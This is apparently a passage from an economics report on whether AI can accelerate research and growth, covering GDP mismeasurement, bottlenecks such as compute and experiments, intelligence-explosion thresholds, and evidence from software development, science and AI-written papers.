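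An error of this size would change the estimates of diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues' figures for research effort and TFP imply a β of about 3.7 for the US economy. If true TFP growth had been half a percentage point higher throughout, β would be about 2.7. Diminishing returns would then be weaker than the official figures suggest, and automated research would achieve more.

### Whether bad measurement explains the productivity slowdown

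American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Smartphones and social networks spread during the second period, so some economists suspected that growth had continued and the statistics had missed it. Syverson (2016) tested this idea in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. He calculates that without the slowdown, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person, so the missing benefits would have to be worth about that much to explain the slowdown.

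He first compared countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data, and the size of the slowdown had no clear relation to how many households had broadband or how much of the economy was in digital industries. If uncounted digital benefits were the cause, the most digital countries should have shown the largest slowdowns.

Syverson then collected estimates of what the internet is worth to its users beyond what they pay. Most were below $150 billion a year. Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh valued the gains from free internet services at over $100 billion a year, or about 0.6% of GDP at the time. The largest estimate came from a method that values the time people spend online. Syverson applied it generously, counting 10.8 hours a day as leisure and valuing each hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90. The gain since 2004 came to $842 billion, less than a third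 of the missing output.

The industries that make computers, software and digital services were also too small to account for all the missing output. They produced 7.7% of GDP in 2004, and their output per worker would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years to fill the gap. By comparison, output per worker in durable manufacturing, the fastest-improving major sector of the previous boom, rose by 83% over about a decade.

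A final test compared national income with national output. If companies pay people to make free products, the wages count as income but there are no sales to count as output. Measured income did exceed measured output on average after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, while productivity was still growing quickly, and the part of income that grew was profits rather than wages.

Syverson concludes that much, and probably most, of the slowdown was real. Aghion and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the missing growth they found increased only modestly after 2005. A constant error makes growth look too low every year, but it cannot make growth appear to slow down.

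The same arithmetic limits how much growth GDP could miss in future. If true growth rose to 10% a year while official growth stayed at 2%, then after ten years the uncounted benefits would be worth more than everything GDP counted. That is possible if AI provides excellent free medicine, teaching and entertainment, but surveys like Brynjolfsson's should be able to detect benefits that large. Such surveys would not settle Trammell's deeper objection, because Syverson's calculation assumes that a true growth rate exists.

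### Measuring welfare without GDP

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes measuring welfare from the value people place on staying alive. Workers accept dangerous jobs only for higher pay, and the difference in pay shows how much money they would give up to reduce their risk of death. Economists use this difference to calculate the value of a statistical life. A person who dies loses all future enjoyment, including that from new goods, clean air or freedom, so the value reflects all of these.

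It is in dollars, though, and an extra dollar means less to someone who already has plenty. Trammell and Jones estimate how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls from interest rates and people's impatience, which gives:

growth of lifetime welfare = growth of the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of an American life grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars. If people discount future welfare by 1% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%, welfare grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the period. A different estimate of the value of life gives a fivefold rise in welfare. The standard method, which assumes that each increase in consumption benefits people less than the last, gives only a doubling.

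These results are preliminary, and Trammell and Jones stress that they are sensitive to the three inputs. An error of one percentage point in any input changes estimated welfare growth by one point a year, which multiplies or divides the total by 2.3 over the period. The sevenfold estimate also implies that welfare fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, despite the internet and many new medical treatments. That is hard to believe, and suggests that the method cannot yet replace GDP.

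### What Trammell expects after full automation

Trammell does not predict that GDP will grow slowly. In a fully automated economy with homothetic tastes, he expects growth to depend on the saving rate and on how fast machines can multiply. Octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he takes this as a lower limit on the rate machines could eventually reach.

He sees about a one in three chance that people will come to spend most of their money on something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human contact, and that this will keep GDP growth from ever rising more than tenfold. When he also allows for new goods and other sources of slow growth, his median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate. For a fully automated economy without such a limit, the middle half of his estimates runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate.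 A range this wide gives almost no guidance about GDP, which is consistent with his argument.

Some of these limits would disappear if governments banned the products that cause them. If nobody could rent a beach or buy a historical artefact, people would spend their money on what machines make, and measured growth could explode even though people would be worse off.

### GDP as a budget

People who want to keep using GDP have a good argument that it is a better guide than any measure of welfare to the economic feedback loop, in which output pays for more machines. Governments can tax only what people earn and spend, and companies need money to buy chips and hire researchers. If AI finds a cure that saves a patient's life and a company sells it for $10, the patient gains enormously, but the sale provides at most $10 for the next round of research. The rest of the patient's gain is consumer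 surplus, which cannot pay for a data centre and which, as Syverson notes, GDP never measured.

Trammell and Jones object that treating GDP as a measure of production does not help, because a world with infinitely more production need not be better. This is a fair objection to using production as a substitute for prosperity, but it does not apply when the question is only how many chips an economy can afford.

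But even for that purpose, chain-weighted real GDP is not quite the right measure, because it divides dollar spending by an average of all prices, when the relevant price is that of chips. Suppose real GDP grows by 2%, average prices stay the same, and a fixed share of GDP goes to chips. If the price of computing power halves, that share buys slightly more than twice as much computing power as the year before. Human researchers' wages, by contrast, tend to rise with national income, so a fixed share of GDP hires roughly the same number of researchers every year, however fast GDP grows.

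## What limits research once thinking is cheap

Each year, a given research budget buys more machine reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to advance far faster as a result. Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of something else, such as computing power for experiments, to limit research. This is the first point on which the main positions on growth disagree. Who is right depends on how well reasoning can replace the other things that research needs, and the answer probably differs between fields.

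### Reasoning and experiments as two inputs

MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for thinking and physical inputs has an elasticity of substitution of 1. For other values of the elasticity σ, with reasoning C and experiments P both equal to 1 today, research effort R is:

R = (a · C^ρ + (1 − a) · P^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the share of research spending that pays for reasoning.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero as reasoning grows, and R approaches a ceiling of P × (1 − a)^(1/ρ). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so C^ρ and R both grow without limit. The table shows research effort when reasoning initially accounts for 70% of spending and the supply of experiments stays fixed.

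| Reasoning, as a multiple of today | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 13 | 126 | 389 |
| 1 million | 3.3 | 16 | 15,800 | 347,000 |
| Unlimited | 3.3 | 17 | No limit | No limit |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of only about two for a tenfold increase in reasoning, but by a factor of about 100,000 for a million-fold increase. Economists have only observed modest changes in the mix of people and equipment, so their data are little help in predicting the effects of the large increases that matter most for AI.

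Progress continues after research effort reaches its ceiling. With σ = 0.7 and MacAskill and Moorhouse's other values, a laboratory system that reached its 17-fold ceiling on the first day would complete about 41 years of normal progress in a decade. The ceiling is proportional to P, so doubling the number of experiments would double it. With an elasticity below 1, abundant reasoning therefore produces a large one-time increase in research effort, which can then grow only as fast as the supply of experiments.

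*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers a stricter limit, in which some steps of research need human insight and have to happen one after another. It applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which a job can go at most ten times as fast if 10% of it cannot be sped up. At that limit, a century of biology would take ten years, which fits Amodei's forecast. The match is weak evidence, however, because the 10% is an assumption. The limit would be twentyfold at 5% and fivefold at 20%.

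### Computing power for AI research

In AI research, an experiment usually means training a model to see whether an idea works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

If people's reasoning accounts for a third of research spending and experiments for the rest, the effect of adding more reasoning depends on how easily it can substitute for experiments. With a thousand times as much reasoning and the same chips, research effort would rise 2.4-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.7, tenfold if it is 1 and 64-fold if it is 1.5. At 0.7, even unlimited reasoning would raise research effort only 2.6-fold. AI companies' research effort has been growing about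 threefold a year, so a 2.6-fold rise would equal about ten months of ordinary growth.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Like Jones and Tonetti, they looked at spending. As computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers, its share of budgets should rise if the elasticity is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

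In one study, two versions of a model gave opposite results on whether computing power can easily replace researchers. It could when computing power was counted directly, but not when it was measured relative to the size of the largest training runs. The second version is based on the idea that a test on a tiny AI model may reveal little about a huge one, so useful experiments have to grow along with the models.

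This choice matters because the largest training runs have grown 4- to 5-fold a year, while the stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold. A company whose chips grew at the average rate could run about a quarter fewer experiments each year if each experiment stayed at a fixed fraction of the largest scale. By that measure, experiments have become scarcer and more expensive, yet companies have kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers could not do without them.

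Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive and do not know whether the need for experimental computing power rises with the size of training runs. One study they cite gives some evidence that it does. It found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest, so small tests would miss part of the gain.

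Erdil and Barnett used an elasticity of 0.7, which comes from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing. It is a reasonable starting point without better data, but a factory's machines and workers are a poor guide to an AI company's chips and researchers. A researcher can redesign an experiment to use a tenth of the computing power, but a factory worker has no comparable way to reduce the steel a car needs. The ceiling also exists only if the elasticity stays below 1 when reasoning becomes thousands of times cheaper, and the manufacturing estimates come from small differences in prices and wages, so they don't cover that case.

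OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey in which staff said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If both losses hurt equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, computing power carries about 1.4 times the weight of people in their research. This is compatible with a serious shortage of computing power, but the survey covers small teams over a few months, so it cannot show what a thousandfold increase in reasoning would do.

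Both time and the number of chips limit research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. It also describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave AI only an 18% chance of soon making six years of progress in two, even in scenarios where AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

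### A threshold of 15% and an estimate of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing an elasticity. They ask how much more research effort a company gets when its AI improves a little, a question that company data could answer directly. They want to know whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies added no staff and no chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires three quantities to multiply to more than 1:

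return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research for AI software, λ/β, at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests of AI systems. Epoch AI's data on training runs imply that tripling computing power adds about 7 points to the index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds as much. This makes the third quantity 6.5 in their units. The product then exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

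With a return of 1, researchers need three times as much effort to keep up the same pace after the efficiency of algorithms triples. The tripling also makes AI about 7 points more capable. If each point adds 15% to research effort, compounded continuously, those 7 points triple it, which is just enough to maintain the pace. If each point adds less, progress slows until the company buys more chips or hires more people.

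Cunningham and colleagues use reports of how much more work AI engineers get done using AI to estimate that research productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 7 points raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Both numbers are very uncertain. The threshold depends on the return to research, and published estimates of algorithmic progress are consistent with returns from 0.4 to 2.1. The threshold would be 38% per point with a return of 0.4 and 7% with a return of 2.1, in which case the estimate of 9% would exceed it.

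The 9% is based mostly on self-reported productivity gains. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains from one recent model. Cunningham and colleagues find such figures hard to interpret. Even if the figures are accurate, engineers who work four times as fast with the same number of chips do not provide four times the research effort, unless chips hardly matter to the research.

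Their paper contains the figures needed for another estimate, based on spending. Older studies of how AI companies can trade training against running costs imply that one more point on the index is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. To get the effect on research effort, that gain has to be multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. If the share were 20%, one point would add 3% to 6% to research effort, well below the threshold. To reach 15%, the share would have to be at least half at the high end of the range, and at the low end even a share of 100% would fall just short.

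Outsiders do not know the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Either 9% is too high, or the older studies understate the value of better AI. The share is rising as companies give more of their research to coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has recently become stronger, and they do not rule out that it will soon sustain itself.

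### Fast AI research with little effect elsewhere

Even if AI research accelerates by itself, the resulting systems may not be much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help produce goods and services. The feedback loop in AI research requires only narrow capabilities. For example, an AI system that is very good at making training cheaper can speed up its successor's development without being able to run a hospital ward.

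More efficient algorithms might push AI far beyond people at optimisation but bring smaller and smaller gains elsewhere. Ord's point about training makes this split plausible, since AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Data on other kinds of work may also be scarce.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency speeds up the next by 25%, but adds only half as much as the previous one to AI's skill at ordinary jobs. AI research accelerates, but AI's progress at ordinary jobs slows by more than a third with each doubling. The total gain in those jobs never exceeds twice the gain from the first doubling, however many follow. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the doublings speed up faster than their effect on those capabilities shrinks.

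Cunningham and colleagues concede that the two kinds of capability overlap. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, and its results could later spread to other work. But the distinction weakens forecasts that automated AI research will lead directly to explosive economic growth. A narrow acceleration would also make research grow faster than GDP, even if factories could be built without delay, because the AI would not yet be good enough for most jobs.

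An AI with narrow skills can also run out of things to improve within AI research. Suppose two kinds of computation each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI nearly eliminates the cost of one. Training then costs about half as much, and further progress on that part saves almost nothing. Some gains also have a natural limit. If the programs that control a chip's basic calculations already use 50% of its capacity, improving them can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining parts.

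### More capable AI or more of it

In the usual ideas production function, enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible for AI research. It would mean enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

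Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, divides AI research into tasks instead. Progress in AI can raise both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of work that AI does with a given number of chips). Tadepalli assumes that people can do every task and that the number of people and chips is fixed. The company assigns both to get as much research done as possible.

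The table uses his formula and his elasticity between tasks, 0.61. AI labour is the work the chips can supply, as a multiple of what the human researchers supply. Research by people alone equals 1.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 80% | AI can do 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 52 | 515 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | 2,170 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it more efficient soon stops helping, because people cannot do their half any faster. Extending AI to more tasks without making it more efficient does not help either, because the same chips have to cover more work. In the first row, AI that can do 95% of the tasks helps no more than AI that can do 50%.

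For this reason an explosion needs both kinds of progress. Let η be the percentage by which a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency, and μ the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Progress with fixed chips and staff accelerates without end if:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

Each expression compares how fast AI improves in one respect with how fast research gets harder. Dividing by 1 − σ accounts for people's ability to concentrate on the tasks that remain. With σ = 0.61, shrinking their share of tasks by 1% raises the most that research could achieve by about 2.6%. In this model, research can explode without ever becoming fully automated if the human share shrinks fast enough.

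Tadepalli estimates the speed of capability growth from METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. This length has doubled every four to seven months. To estimate how many tasks are longer than any given length, he assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks above a given length falls by the same fraction each time that length doubles. For example, if 40% of tasks take more than two hours and 28% take more than four, about 20% take more than eight. Each doubling of METR's measure would then remove 30% of the tasks that only people can do.

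Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both central values exceed 1, though efficiency's only barely does. When he draws the inputs at random from their likely ranges, an explosion occurs in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80%. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of cases where efficiency improves most slowly, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ tenfold.

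The 49% covers only the uncertainty within the model, so it is not a complete forecast. Tadepalli counts the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments, so the shortage that Whitfill and Wu investigated cannot occur in the model. His capability estimate also assumes that the length of a task is the main obstacle to automating it. A short decision about which question to study may be harder to automate than a long programming job with a clear goal. If so, capability is growing more slowly than he estimates.

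Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because the two apply to different stages of automation. The 9% describes what better AI adds to research now, while people still do a large part of the work, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process leads after AI has taken over most tasks. A feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today can therefore still cause one later, as long as growth in chips and staff keeps AI research advancing in the meantime.

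### How much machines could speed up other sciences

AI research needs little besides computers, but chemistry also requires physical experiments. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) offers a model for comparing fields, in which AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the other tasks hold research back. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. (Benjamin Jones is Summers's co-author, not the economist Jones who wrote about weak links.)

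A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. Compared with machines that cost as much as people for the same work, its progress speeds up by a factor of:

(γ · M^(σ − 1) + 1 − γ)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do, M is how many times more cheaply they do those tasks than people would, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below 1. With σ = 0.5 and machines doing half of the tasks, a 100-fold cost advantage makes research 3.3 times as fast. A 10,000-fold advantage makes it 3.9 times as fast, and no cost advantage can make it more than 4 times as fast. If machines keep their 100-fold advantage but learn to do three quarters of the tasks, research becomes 9.5 times as fast. Once machines have a large cost advantage, learning new tasks speeds up research far more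 than improving at the tasks they already do.

If machines become 1% better at their research tasks, progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending. This rule, which resembles Hulten's theorem and holds only for small improvements, gives what Benjamin Jones, borrowing a phrase from Amodei, calls the marginal returns to intelligence. In the example, the machines' share is 50% when they cost the same as people, but only 9% when they are 100 times cheaper. At that point, a further 10% improvement speeds up research by less than 1%. Research managers could calculate this share from their own accounts.

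He later helped to lead Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which quantifies the differences between fields. It analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), the team divided science into 7,262 tasks and estimated that AI could already take over 27% to 52% of the working hours in a new research project, with a median of 38%. Full use of current AI would multiply research output by 2.02 in statistics and 1.96 in computer science.

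The team also considered a future AI that could do everything except physical work. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that research output would then rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where people would still have to run experiments.

If people spend all their time on the tasks that machines cannot do, and every project still needs the same amount of those tasks, a 15-fold gain in research output leaves them about 7% of the original work. A three- or fourfold gain leaves 25% to 33%. Technology would speed up less than research output. With β = 3.1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, 15 times the research effort everywhere would produce about 56 years of normal progress in a decade, and 3.5 times the effort would produce about 24 years.

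Use of Claude already follows the same pattern. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026) reports that computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers but account for 32.7% of research sessions with Claude Code, the version for programming. Collecting data takes up 28.6% of researchers' time but about 12% of sessions, while writing takes up 16% of their time and 32% of ordinary Claude sessions. These figures show where people choose to use one product, which only partly reflects what AI can do. The accompanying survey of 528 scientists included only active users of AI, mostly from the life and health sciences.

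Interviews with laboratory and field scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) help explain the gap. Most of the scientists used AI at a computer to plan experiments or analyse results, but rarely during the physical work. AI's usefulness can also vary within laboratory science. *AI in Science*, by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, contrasts biology, which has large amounts of data for AI to learn from, with physics, where the surprising observations that lead to new theories are rare.

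If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that they do. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and spend most of that time on more research. Nearly half of the 637 American and British researchers they surveyed also described a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). The survey relies on what scientists remember. Google paid for it, but a company that sells AI has little reason to invent a backlog.

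Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues, more optimistically, that science has always depended on a limited number of talented people and that chips could remove that limit. Even if a thousand AI researchers could not solve one problem much faster than ten, they could work on a thousand problems at once. This is a good reply to the problem of duplicated work but a weaker one to a shortage of equipment, since a thousand projects that each need an hour on the same microscope still have to queue.

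### Human judgement

Someone also has to decide which results matter. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* describes how the physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to help write 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. He found that the results were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work. An ecologist told him that colleagues would probably not care about one finding, then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in his own field but tended to accept them in others.

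Other evidence suggests that people's attention is scarce. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists ask ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needs more expertise. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

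Unlike the limit set by laboratory work, the limit set by human judgement could be removed by better AI without anyone building anything. About 40% of the researchers in Anthropic's survey expect AI to carry out entire projects without human direction by 2030, although people who already use AI heavily may be more optimistic than their colleagues. Until AI can choose good questions and recognise its own mistakes, each additional result takes some of an expert's time. Expert attention would then replace P in the formula for reasoning and experiments.

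### Drug trials and calendar time

AI can greatly speed up some steps in drug development, but others take a fixed time. Inc. Russia describes Divergence Labs, a company looking for a treatment for food allergies. In one month, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants for the company, largely without help. In the first laboratory tests, 20 of them could detach the allergy-triggering molecule from immune cells, and three did so better than the standard drug.

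At another company, Mithril Medicine, the founder and only employee worked with Claude and 11 outside laboratories on two rare muscle diseases. He went from an idea to promising results in mice in less than 18 months. If further tests confirm those results, trials in people can begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Learning whether a drug keeps people alive for five years then takes five years, unless doctors find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

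Suppose a new drug needs four years of research and six years of trials. Unlimited reasoning would cut the total from ten years to six, so each drug would arrive 1.7 times as fast. If better planning also halved the trials, the total would fall to three years.

The waiting time delays new drugs but does not by itself limit how many arrive each year. A country that runs ten times as many trials at once gets ten times as many results after the same six years, if it can find the patients, doctors and money. Waiting delays research more when each trial depends on the results of the last. If researchers need three such trials in a row to understand a disease, they must wait 18 years, however many other trials take place.

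Reasoning could also make each trial more useful. If one drug in ten now succeeds in trials, and better predictions raised this to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. In this example, better selection could increase the number of drugs at most tenfold, because every trial would then succeed.

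## What the measurements show so far

By late 2026, AI had greatly increased the amount of code that many programmers produce, but US statistics showed no clear acceleration in technology. Most of the gain disappears before it reaches the national accounts. Software is the best field for studying where this happens, because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily and their tools record every step from a line of code to a finished product.

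### More code per programmer

Programmers submit a "pull request" to ask colleagues to check their changes and merge them into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and found that output per person came close to doubling in the tenth month.

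To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect, because early adopters already produced far more before they had the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. With strict controls for company-wide changes, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level at the developers' actual rate of use, and it took about nine months of use to double. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

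The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so few others could have expected a larger gain at the time. Even so, the gain was very small in the oldest parts of its code. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI helped developers finish isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, and a field study in which experienced developers became 19% slower.

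The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the gain in output. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of the company's pull requests. If people had kept writing as much as before, output would have risen tenfold. It only doubled, because AI wrote much of the code that people would otherwise have written. The gap is even wider in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

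The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research in August. The company used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, and neither figure measures how much less research it would have done without Claude.

Someone also has to check the additional code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews soon covered more of the code than human reviews did, and people more often approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair did not rise, which suggests that quality did not fall, at least as far as quickly visible mistakes are concerned.

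Human review has become less common in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. At least 17% of recent pull requests show traces of AI use. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few very productive contributors probably cause it. Among the contributors who automate most, the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Research can speed up without better AI if people stop checking it, but the mistakes they miss may slow it down later.

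### From code to products that people use

A merged pull request still has to go through more stages before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happens at each stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: programs that complete the line a developer is typing, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a whole task alone.

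They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been less reliable, because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately. The two groups' activity followed similar trends before adoption, which supports the comparison. However, developers chose their own tools. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

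| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. People still review the code, fit the pieces together and decide when a version is ready. The pattern implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between what AI supplies and the human effort at the next stage. If code and human effort were the only inputs and had equal weight, doubling the code without more human effort would raise output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

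This is one of the few estimates of the elasticity that come from the use of AI itself, and it lies between the 0.2 and 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti have used for the whole economy. But it assumes that human bottlenecks explain the entire pattern. AI may also write longer code for the same feature, which would inflate the first row of the table. A major new version counts as one release, the same as a small correction, so the 30% understates the gain if each release now contains more. The data also leave out most of the software that companies build for their own use.

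Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether people use the additional software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, although the increase varied widely between marketplaces. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. We cannot tell from the data whether many of the additional apps are poor or people need more time to discover the good ones.

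Even the 30% gain would be hard to see in national statistics. By Hulten's theorem, if an industry that makes up 2% of GDP produced 30% more with the same resources, productivity in the whole economy would rise by about 0.6%. That is 0.15 percentage points a year over the four years since the first of these tools appeared.

### Research papers and their errors

AI can also produce research papers in large numbers, but their value depends on whether they are correct. This is easier to check in mathematics because a computer can verify proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

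Economics has no equivalent of Lean. At the University of Zurich, David Yanagizawa-Drott runs a project called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE), in which AI agents write whole papers on the effects of government policies. He and Olaf Willner used an AI system to check 1,000 of these papers, according to The Economist. It flagged errors in all of them and severe errors in 842.

The Economist then worked with Refine, a company that verifies research, to check 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. About one in ten contained a grave error. Comparing these papers with the APE papers is unfair to the AI system, because journals reject most submissions and the APE papers went through no such selection. The two checks also used different methods, and only the check of the journal papers included a human reviewer.

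Errors may not be the main weakness. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares 912 APE papers with 41 from two leading journals, and according to The Economist, most of the difference in quality lies in the ideas rather than the execution. This is hard to reconcile with 842 severe errors in 1,000 papers. One possible explanation is that APE's own rankings come from an AI model that compares papers two at a time and may overlook mistakes that a thorough check would find.

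Another problem is that an AI agent can easily try hundreds of versions of a statistical test and report the one that happens to give a striking result. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that guarding against this would take about 50 additional checks for a paper by a human author and 7,000 for one by an AI agent.

AI might reduce this burden if it could also do the checking. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave three AI models published papers containing mistakes he had helped to correct. He concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably find the flaw without human judgement. His test was small, and some of the published corrections may have been in the models' training data. In a larger exercise, Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI systems reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the methods.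 When the results differed, the original authors were at fault about as often as the AI. Better models made a smaller share of the mistakes, so AI may soon improve existing research as well as add to it.

These results mean that the number of papers is a poor measure of research effort in the growth models. A thousand flawed papers can even reduce the effort that goes into new work if experts must spend time sorting through them. The *Journal of Political Economy*, for example, plans to charge up to $500 per submission in 2027 to discourage low-quality papers.

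### Why AI progress looks steady

AI companies now use AI throughout their research, yet the pace of AI progress has changed little. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress.

Diminishing returns would produce this combination of rising effort and steady progress, because effort has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return to research of about 1 for AI software. At that return, the yearly tripling of effort is only enough to keep algorithmic efficiency tripling each year.

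The index has risen about as fast as its usual drivers would suggest. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, and four- to fivefold growth in the largest training runs adds another 9 to 10. The total of 16 or 17 points accounts for the index's rise without an additional boost from AI researchers. This check is rough because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

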